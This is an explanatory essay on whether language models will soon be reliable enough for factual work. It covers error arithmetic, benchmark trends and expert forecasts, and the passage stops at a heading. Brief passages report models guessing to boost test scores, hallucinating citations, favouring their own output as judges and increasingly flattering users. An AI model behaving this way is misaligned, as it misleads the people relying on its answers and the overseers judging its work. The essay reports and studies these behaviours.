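# Will current language models become reliable enough for factual work within a few years?

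## What reliability means and when an error rate is tolerable

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to written instructions. People use the best-known ones, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, write software, summarise documents and answer customers. The models have improved quickly, but they still give wrong answers to questions that they usually get right. Some people expect this weakness to fade within a few years. Others think the models suit creative work better, and expect the remaining errors to keep the models out of factual work, meaning work whose output (an answer, a calculation, a record) someone can judge right or wrong. The two groups disagree partly because they often use "reliability" in different senses.

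### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random choice is the most obvious reason two runs of the same prompt can differ. If a model gives "1912" a probability of 70% and "1913" a probability of 25%, about a quarter of its answers will contain "1913".

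Operators can stop the software from picking tokens at random by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token. Answers still vary. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the cause to how servers batch requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, changes the order. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one is chosen. The company asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New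 York City".

According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in the first tokens can change how a model reasons step by step, and so change its accuracy. Engineers can force a model to give identical output each time it runs the same prompt. When Thinking Machines rewrote the numerical routines to do this, all 1,000 runs matched, but in a speed test on a smaller model the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. This makes the output repeatable but doesn't correct errors. If the model's answer is wrong, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and a user who words the question differently may still get a different answer.

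The dispute concerns the current architecture, which is built around a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs the earlier tokens against one another to compute the probabilities of the next one. Developers first train the network to predict text from a huge collection (pretraining), then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic graders judge to be good. The model often writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can call tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. A model that uses these steps and tools still counts as the current architecture, but a wholly different design, such as a system that derives its answers by logical rules from a database of facts, does not.

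The verdict depends on where one draws this line, because the additions remove real errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered "2" or "3" each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, 1. Someone who considers only the bare predictor will mistake the miscount for a limit of the technology, although the same technology counts correctly when used differently.

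### Capability, accuracy and reliability

Capability is what a model can do in at least some attempts. Accuracy is the average share of tasks it gets right. Reliability is how consistently it gives correct output across repeated runs, reworded requests and similar cases.

Suppose two models attempt the same hundred tasks. Model A fails the same five tasks on every run and never fails the others. Model B can do all hundred, but has a 5% chance of failing each task on any given run. Both average 95% accuracy, and running each task once is not enough to distinguish them.

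Researchers use three measures to report the results of repeated runs. Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it answers correctly at least once in k attempts, which suits tasks where someone can recognise a correct solution on sight. Pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all k attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where every customer with the same problem should get the same correct treatment. Pass^k falls quickly as k grows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out a task over several steps with tools) that succeeds in 75% of runs. If the runs are independent, it succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

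Models A and B are equally accurate, but B is more capable and A is more consistent. Over ten runs, Model A scores 95% on both pass@10 (at least one run succeeds) and pass^10 (all ten runs succeed). Model B scores almost 100% on pass@10 and about 60% on pass^10.

A safety engineer would usually pick A. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that targeted repairs and guardrails are possible when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they move from task to task. This advantage depends on someone having found the five tasks that A fails. Until then, A's errors are harder to notice than B's, because running the task again repeats them. B's errors show up as disagreement between runs, and a majority vote over three runs would raise its accuracy from 95% to at least 99.3% if the errors are independent. Actual models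 make both kinds of error, and which remedies can work depends on how much of the 5% is of each kind.

Results can also vary with wording. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and Rabanser and colleagues count a system that serves only one of them as unreliable, whatever its average performance. They also explain why nobody can simply reuse the older engineering definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. It requires an agreed idea of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. But an agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, its users may ask it for anything, and the web pages and software around it keep changing. A reliability figure for a language model therefore applies only to a particular set of tasks.

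### Errors that a model presents as facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model should have abstained, which means declining to answer because it was unsure. A model can avoid every hallucination by abstaining on nearly every question, so an error rate means little without the share of questions the model answered.

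To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some measure of its own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But if Model B attached "95% sure" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated and its user would still have no idea which answers to check. The user also needs what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, meaning that the model gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

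### The break-even rule

The reliability gap is the difference between how reliable a model is at a task and how reliable it must be for someone to hand the task over to it. The gap narrows as models improve, but the reliability required depends on the task, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose that a correct answer saves v and an error that nobody detects costs L. If the model is right with probability p, the average gain from using it without any check is pv − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

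p > L / (v + L).

Suppose a correct answer saves $20 of somebody's time. If an undetected error costs $5, the model pays for itself once it is right more than 20% of the time. If an undetected error costs $1,000, it has to be right more than 98% of the time, so a model that is right 95% of the time would save money in the first case but lose money in this one.

The rule assigns a value of zero to not using the model, which assumes that the person who would otherwise do the task never makes mistakes, but people do. At 95% accuracy and a $1,000 loss per error, unchecked use of the model loses an average of $31 a task. A person who errs on 3% of the same tasks loses $30, almost the same amount. Compared with that person, the model breaks even at a success rate of about 95% instead of 98%. Requiring a model to be perfect is therefore too strict a standard for most office work.

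A check changes the sum again. Let it cost c per answer and catch a share d of the errors, and assume that a caught error does no harm and saves nothing. Use then pays when

pv − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c > 0.

With p = 0.95, v = $20, L = $1,000, d = 0.9 and c = $10, checking turns an average loss of $31 a task into a gain of $4. It also lowers the success rate needed to break even from 98% to just under 92%. The gain disappears if the check catches fewer than 82% of the errors, and a tired reviewer skimming fluent text may well catch fewer than that.

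Checking a model's output is not always worth the cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) classes a task as economically unverifiable when checking the output costs more than anyone is willing to pay for it. In the example, the most anyone will pay is $20, so if checking costs more than that, a checked answer loses money even if the model is never wrong.

Letting the model abstain can provide some of the benefit of higher accuracy and is easier to achieve. Suppose the 95% average combines two groups: 80% of the tasks, on which the model is right 99.5% of the time, and 20%, on which it is right 77% of the time. Answering everything loses $31 a task. Answering only the first group and passing the rest to a person gains about $12 for each task that comes in, even though the model is no more accurate on either group. The model does, however, have to identify which group a task belongs to.

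Kalai and colleagues propose including the break-even rule in test instructions. Under this rule, a model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. Ordinary tests don't deduct points for mistakes, which amounts to setting L at zero, so guessing is always worthwhile.

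Early evidence is mixed on whether a model can follow such an instruction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained with rewards of this form and given the target in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is progress, since a model trained earlier by another group did not respond to the target at all. But the model still missed the 90% target by nine points while declining about half the questions, and results from a small model are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

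The tolerable error rate also depends on whose loss goes into the formula. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can save effort by handing tasks to a less accurate AI system. Most of the damage from errors falls on the institution, so delegation can benefit the worker and harm the institution. Applied to the example, an employee who saves $20 worth of effort and expects to bear $5 of a $1,000 loss will be content with a model that is right a quarter of the time, while the employer needs one that is right 98% of the time. Wide use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable enough.

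### How high the requirement can go

In January 2026 a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. By the break-even rule, a 98% threshold means that an undetected error costs about fifty times what a correct answer saves. Plenty of ordinary work fits this description, such as tax filings and contract clauses.

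Safety engineering requires much higher reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For SIL 4, the strictest level of an industrial safety standard, they give a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. These figures aren't directly comparable to test scores, because both count only dangerous failures and the aviation figure is per hour rather than per task, but they show how strict requirements can be. If a correct answer saves $20, the required accuracy under the rule reaches 99.999% once an undetected error costs about $2 million.

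It is also hard to confirm that a model meets a high reliability requirement. If a model makes no errors in n independent tasks, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. The table applies this to a task on which a correct answer saves $20.

| Cost of an undetected error | Required success rate | Error-free test tasks needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20% | 2 |
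| $180 | 90% | about 30 |
| $1,000 | 98% | about 150 |
| $2 million | 99.999% | about 300,000 |

A reliability test must have a smaller share of faulty tasks than the share the model gets wrong. METR estimates that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. None of its existing task sets comes near that. A model could therefore exceed the reliability that a task requires without anyone being able to show it.

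How reliable a model needs to be also depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that if an agent completes nine tasks in ten and nobody can predict which ones it will fail, it may still help a person who supervises it, but it shouldn't work alone. A programmer who reads every suggested line can catch errors before using the code, but no one reviews the decisions of an unattended refund system.

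### What "closing the gap" could mean

No single success rate makes a model reliable enough for all factual work, so the forecast that models will become reliable enough within a few years (by about 2030) is several forecasts, each with a different standard. Some standards are much harder to meet than others, and people often cite evidence that models will meet an easy one to argue that they will meet a hard one.

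1. On ordinary factual questions, models will be right often enough for unchecked use wherever an error is cheap.
2. A model that can answer a question will answer it correctly nearly every time, however the user words it, so that pass^k comes close to pass@k.
3. Models will still make mistakes, but they will abstain when unsure, and the answers they do give will meet a stated target such as 98%.
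4. Models will complete long tasks, in which one early slip can spoil the rest, as dependably as they now complete short ones.
5. Models together with affordable checks will reach the level that expensive errors demand.
6. Models will reach that level alone, with nobody checking.

The pessimistic claim requires the same care. A model that makes too many errors to set drug doses unsupervised may still be reliable enough to write a first draft of an expense report that an accountant will read. Models are unfit for factual work in general only if they fall short even where an error does little harm or the output is easy to check.

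## The case that rapid improvement will close the gap

People who expect reliable models within a few years point to how fast the models have improved, and to training methods that ought to remove errors as well as add abilities. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke about hallucinations in a talk at The Economic Club of New York (2023). He told his audience to "assume that those issues are going to be dealt with very soon", rather than suppose they would last another decade. His deadline has passed, but the view has better support now than it had then.

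In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, and better software for running models as agents. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of their paper, Kalai and colleagues rejected the idea that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." They added that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. The defensible form of the optimistic view is therefore that models will be right nearly every time they answer and will otherwise admit that they are unsure.

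### How training can make a model more dependable

Pretraining text isn't labeled true or false. Kalai and colleagues explain that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a pet's birthday doesn't, so a model that has learned only patterns has to guess it. Later training can supply the missing labels. In one form of reinforcement learning, developers collect problems whose answers software can check, such as sums or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the software grades the attempts. Training then makes the token choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

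The average grade over many attempts is pass@1, so this training raises pass@1. If the model already solves a problem some of the time, a higher pass@1 makes it more reliable on that problem. A model that solves a problem in 60% of attempts will solve it ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time. If training raises the 60% to 95%, the chance of ten successes in a row rises about a hundredfold, to 60%, even though the model has gained no new abilities.

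The method gives the model less to learn from as errors become rare. In a common version, the model learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a batch of eight correct attempts. At a 60% success rate, about 98% of such batches contain both right and wrong attempts. At 95% the share falls to 34%, and at 99% to 8%. Developers can run more attempts or look for harder variants of the same problem, but each further cut in the error rate takes more computing.

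The choice of what to reward also matters, because guessing raises a model's score whenever wrong answers aren't penalized. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. By guessing less, the newer model made about a third as many errors, with only slightly fewer correct answers. But it was still right on only 46% of the questions it answered, which is far too low for unchecked use in most jobs.

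Longer reasoning can let a model catch mistakes before it answers. It can redo a sum, try another method or check a draft answer against the conditions in the question, and reinforcement learning strengthens these behaviors when they lead to correct results. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

Rechecking can also spoil a correct answer. Suppose 5% of a model's first answers are wrong, and rechecking repairs 60% of those errors but spoils 1% of the correct answers. The error rate drops from 5% to about 3%. If rechecking spoils slightly more than 3% of the correct answers, the whole gain disappears. This limit is lower for more accurate models. If only 1% of first answers are wrong and rechecking still repairs 60% of them, the limit is about 0.6%.

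Tools let models look up or calculate answers instead of recalling them. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which retrieval, where software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, significantly reduced hallucination on tasks that depend on knowledge. It also describes engineers connecting models to databases, solvers and rule-based programs when a task needs consistent reasoning over many steps. A calculator does long multiplication correctly, so the remaining risk is that the model enters the wrong numbers or never calls the calculator. A model with a search engine can look up a stranger's birthday instead of guessing it, provided it opens a page about the right person.

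### The record of improvement

Scores on hard tests have risen faster than most people expected. When Phan and colleagues released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of them correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The tools may explain part of the rise, but optimists count them as part of the technology.

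Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. Models scored 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd judged that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven in September.

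Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

One of the forecasts Todd scored is more directly about reliability. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Most forecasters expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The 80% horizon is a stricter measure than the usual 50% horizon, which METR says is doubling about every 3.6 months. But a model that fails one task in five is still far from reliable enough for an employer to let it handle a tax filing unsupervised.

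Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, and graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July 2026. Todd estimates 70–90%. This is a good result for a scenario that many readers considered extreme, and it suggests that aggressive forecasts of capability deserve more weight than they used to get.

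The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, also has a good record by his own count. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he scored sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The list, which he reprints in *Review of past predictions*, included forecasts that unreliability and hallucinations would both "continue to haunt generative AI". Todd and Marcus can both be right because they were scoring different things. Todd's clearest cases concern how difficult a problem models can solve, while Marcus predicted that errors would continue. A model that hallucinates in one answer out of 500 would satisfy that prediction as well as one that hallucinates in one out of five. Neither scorecard measures how quickly the error rate on ordinary questions is falling.

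### How long known weaknesses last

In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University came closer to measuring this by asking how long a published result about language models stays true. They took 50 widely cited findings, most of them about flaws, and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of the effect's strength against model release date, where 1 meant the effect was as strong as in the original paper and 0 meant it was gone. They called a finding expired if its trend line stood at 0.2 or less by 30 September 2026.

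| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, inventing citations, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | questions that need two linked facts, instructions spread over several turns, hallucinations in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgement |
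| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | models favouring their own output when they act as judges, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Many of the failures that newer models have overcome were mistakes on easy questions, and this is the best evidence that models have become more dependable as well as more capable. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. Turner (2026), in his commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the strongest models' rate of invented citations is at or near zero.

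The disappearance of another flaw, giving up correct answers when challenged, also matters for rechecking. A model that drops a correct answer when a user objects may also drop it when rereading its own work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) likewise found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation.

Vladimir Gubailovsky, in TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), wrote that nearly half of the weaknesses researchers had described in language models disappeared, after an average of 16 months. That average covers only those that did disappear. He also reported that about 60% of all the described weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the finding, but a stereotyped way of describing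 Black women lasted more than three years.

The other half of the headline, that models increasingly flatter users, is based on a single finding about praise. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception had expired.

An expired weakness may still be too common for factual work. By Queen and Zou's definition, invented citations would count as expired once their rate fell from 55% to 11%, but no lawyer could file a brief in which one reference in nine was fictitious. The rate did fall well below 11%, though their definition doesn't require that.

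The reason the flaws went away also affects what one can infer from them. In *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026), Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Companies are most likely to hear about the problems described in widely cited findings. If developers fixed those one at a time, unpublicised flaws may be fading more slowly than the 50 in the study. General improvement probably explains some of the change, because arithmetic in unusual number bases and searching long texts draw on skills that models use in all kinds of tasks. Queen and Zou's data can't separate the two explanations.

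Optimists can fairly reply that published evidence of weakness is usually out of date. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Half of them appeared more than 15.6 months after the release of the model they tested, and over two thirds of those published in 2026 tested a model at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but which had tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

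Better models don't immediately reduce the errors in work that people produce with them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone pointed to works that don't exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Many authors presumably used older or cheaper models than those at the top of Queen and Zou's chart, and evidently didn't look up the references.

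### The forecasts that hallucination would end

Technology executives have predicted when hallucination will end. In June 2023 Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, posted that it would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*. That October, he told the Economic Club of New York that it would probably happen "in the next two years". Also in June 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a question in Delhi from a professor whose recipe-writing program could ruin a meal by inventing one ingredient. Altman replied, "I think it will take us a year and a half, two years", after which "we won't still talk about these", as O'Brien reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...* (2023). Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, expected an even earlier end, if Marcus remembers correctly. Marcus told The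 Star for *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) that Hoffman had offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months, but wouldn't take a $100,000 wager.

Altman's two-year timeline ended in June 2025. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that "hallucinations remain a fundamental challenge for all large language models", so he was wrong that people would no longer be talking about them. His milder prediction, that the problem would be in "a much, much better place", has held up well.

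Suleyman's forecast is harder to score because he seems to have meant less than his words suggested. Marcus offered him a $25,000 bet and then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. By the break-even rule, a model that is right 80% of the time is worth using unchecked only where an undetected error costs less than four times what a correct answer saves. This condition rules out most medical, legal and accounting work. Suleyman made a similar point later, when he was in charge of AI at Microsoft. He said in *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence* that a prototype that works 80% of the time can look good, but a consumer product has to "nail the 99th percentile experience".

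Both men also began to describe the behaviour as useful. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, Altman said at a 2023 conference that much of the systems' value was tied to hallucination. A few months later, in the World Economic Forum session *Davos 2024 how to trust technology*, Suleyman said that a model gives slightly different answers when someone repeats a question, and that he thought of this "more as creativity". A bookkeeper needs to eliminate that variation, even if it is useful in creative writing.

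Suleyman was wrong about the date, and his argument from scale was also flawed. He said that each generation of models used about ten times as much computing power as the one before, and he expected models 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 within five years. But more pretraining can't make an arbitrary fact predictable. Much of the progress since then appears to have come from reasoning, tools and rewards for abstaining, none of which he mentioned in his argument.

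The optimists' forecasts could be late and still come true within a few years. Todd found that company leaders' forecasts took up to three times as long as they said. Tripling Suleyman's year and a half gives the end of 2027, and tripling Altman's two years gives mid-2029. These dates may be too early, because Todd studied forecasts about what models would be able to do, and forecasts that errors will disappear may slip further.

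### Whether gains on hard questions carry over to easy ones

The rise from 8% to 74% on expert questions is impressive, but a firm that wants to automate invoices cares about the rise from 95% to 99.8%. We can compare the two using odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the odds rose from about 0.09 to 2.9, a factor of 33. If the odds on an easy task at 95% accuracy rose by the same factor, accuracy would reach 99.84%, or one error in about 630 answers. That would exceed the 98% required in the earlier example of a $1,000 error, but not the 99.999% required for a $2 million one.

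The factor may not be the same for easy questions as for expert ones. A model usually fails an expert question because it lacks some knowledge or skill, which more training can provide. On easy questions, it often already has what it needs. In July 2026, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported tests of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from every family sometimes failed to use knowledge that a separate probe had shown they had. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but teaching a model more facts is unlikely to fix this problem. More knowledge can even make it harder for a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

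In a small independent test, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the pseudonymous programmer NinjaHawk (2026) put 2,336 science, mathematics and general exam questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt, and it got about 97% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. The other 3% can account for only one or two of the seven percentage points of error. The rest must come from questions the model failed every time, because it lacked the knowledge or because the answer key was wrong. Training the model to answer consistently what it now gets right only some of the time would therefore raise its scores on these tests very little.

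Testing a question four times will usually miss rare errors, however. A model that gets a question wrong once in fifty tries will get it right four times in a row 92% of the time, and NinjaHawk's method would then count the question as always right. One in fifty is the highest error rate acceptable in the $1,000 example.

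## The case that errors will keep language models unfit for factual work

Sceptics can accept all the progress of the past three years and still argue that a probably correct answer is useless in some jobs, because the person who asked for it can't tell whether it is right. Their argument rests on four premises.

1. Factual work requires trust: people act on the answer without doing the work again.
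2. A model's wrong answers look just like its right ones.
3. Finding the errors takes about as much effort as doing the work.
4. The error rate won't soon fall far enough for people to stop checking.

Better models could make the claims about how errors look and how slowly they will disappear false. How much trust is needed and how hard the output is to check depend mostly on the task. A programmer can run a test that exposes a faulty line of code in seconds, but a wrong sales figure can go unnoticed in a report for years.

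By the break-even rule, if checking a model's output takes as much effort as doing the work, using the model with checks saves no effort, however accurate it is. The model could still be worth using without checks, so the argument holds only for tasks where errors are so serious that models can't reach the required success rate. Some theorists make the stronger claim that language models can never stop making errors, but the four premises don't require that.

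### Questions with only one right answer

In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes asking ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The Census Bureau had published the number, 21,982, but ChatGPT gave him a specific wrong one. He directed it to the census, gave it the PDF, told it where in the document to look and asked it to browse the web, but it never found the right figure.

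Evans was most bothered that he couldn't have spotted the error without doing the work himself. A better model might have been more likely to be right, but that wouldn't have helped someone who needed the actual figure. He limited his claim to questions that have definite wrong answers, where the user isn't an expert and would have to repeat the work to check it. He didn't extend it to software or marketing copy, where people can usually see or test for mistakes.

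The census example supports the premise about checking less than it seems to. Most of the work was finding the right document, and ChatGPT linked to it in one of its wrong answers. If the model had also named the page and the table cell, Evans could have checked the number in a minute. Checking an answer takes as much work as finding it when the model gives no usable source, or when the answer depends on combining many sources. The example is also weak evidence of how often current models err, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

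Evans was unsure how long the problem would last. He wrote that error rates were, as far as anyone knew, "a fundamental property of the technology" that a bit more engineering would not fix. But he allowed that models might converge on being right 99.99% of the time, in which case it might not matter whether they understood anything. This is a large concession, because if a correct answer saves $20, a model with 99.99% accuracy is worth using unchecked until an undetected error costs about $200,000.

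Evans also noticed evidence against the premise that wrong answers look like right ones. When he asked Claude the elevator question, it replied that it would probably hallucinate and declined to answer. He concluded that models are bad at detecting whether they are wrong but very good at predicting whether they would probably be wrong. But in one of the two later tests of agents that Rabanser, Kapoor and their co-workers ran, most models' stated confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

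### Reliability as a separate property

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more cautious argument than Evans's. They think poor reliability will hold back the use of agents unless developers work on it directly, because greater accuracy doesn't automatically make agents more reliable. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes how often a model fails, which accuracy measures, from how it fails. A reliable colleague gives consistent answers, copes when conditions aren't perfect, admits to being unsure and makes mistakes that others can repair. A model could become more accurate without improving in any of these ways. In some cases, larger models were less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of doing a task.

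The three researchers give reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of measures involved some judgement, although they made it before running the experiments. Accuracy might also rise so high that the remaining failures no longer matter, however unpredictable they are. For agents working alone where errors are very costly, they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. Reliability may also be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight-line extension of their trend would have agents perfectly reliable in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

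Rabanser and colleagues set a much stricter threshold than most office work needs. An employer who loses $1,000 per error on a $20 task needs 98% accuracy, so the employer could still hand over the task even if Rabanser and colleagues are right about unattended agents in power plants.

A more pessimistic essay, Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026), claims that unreliability will last "well into the future", though its author admits that nobody can defend this confidently. It argues that steady progress needs exponential growth in computing power, because test scores rise by roughly equal steps each time developers multiply computing power by the same factor. Effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022, but shortages of money and electricity may end that growth. Most of the recent gains also came from reinforcement learning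 on problems that software can grade, chiefly in mathematics and programming. The author doubts that this method will work as well on office tasks, where success is hard to define and business practices keep changing.

This last point is weakest for factual work, because someone can judge its output right or wrong, as this kind of training requires. Judging a tax return may still take an expert an hour. The author also expected trouble from the US government's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5, which might have made developers hold back stronger models. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

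The essay's evidence comes from ten recent tests of realistic work. On customer support for a fictional bank, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks in a single attempt. On long office projects, Claude Fable 5 managed 3%. These scores show that the models tested couldn't replace the staff who do such work, but they are poor evidence that reliability is a separate obstacle, because a model that completes 3% of projects mostly lacks the ability to do them. The author criticises a well-known index of AI progress for relying on pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, because it measures capability, but then uses the pass@1 score from the banking test to argue that reliability improves more slowly.

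### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow approach to dependability the "march of nines". A system has one nine if it works 90% of the time, two if it works 99% and three if it works 99.9%. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). A demonstration needs only the first nine, so an impressive one can come many years before a usable product.

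Each additional nine of reliability (from 90% to 99% to 99.9%) is harder to reach partly because rarer failures leave less to learn from, as in reinforcement learning. A developer who wants 100 failures to study needs about 1,000 runs at 90% reliability, 10,000 at 99% and 100,000 at 99.9%. If the developer had to find failures by waiting for them, each nine would take ten times as many runs as the last. If computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could offset this by running a search ten times larger each year.

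The march of nines is less pessimistic than it sounds, because equal work per nine means that a steady effort cuts the error rate by the same factor every year. How soon a model becomes reliable enough for a task depends on how long each nine takes and how many the task requires. Karpathy recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. The table applies that pace to a model that starts at 95% accuracy on a task where a correct answer saves $20.

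| Target accuracy | Time from 95% at Tesla's pace | Costliest undetected error at which unchecked use pays |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8 to 12 months | about $1,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 to 4 years | about $20,000 |
| 99.999% | 6 to 9 years | about $2 million |

The pace is only an illustration, because Karpathy wasn't sure of the number of nines and language models may improve faster or slower than cars. A model that improved this slowly would be accurate enough for much ordinary factual work by about 2030, but not nearly accurate enough for work where a single error costs millions. Karpathy called the remaining problems difficult but tractable, and guessed that agents would need about a decade to work like employees.

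### What driverless cars can teach

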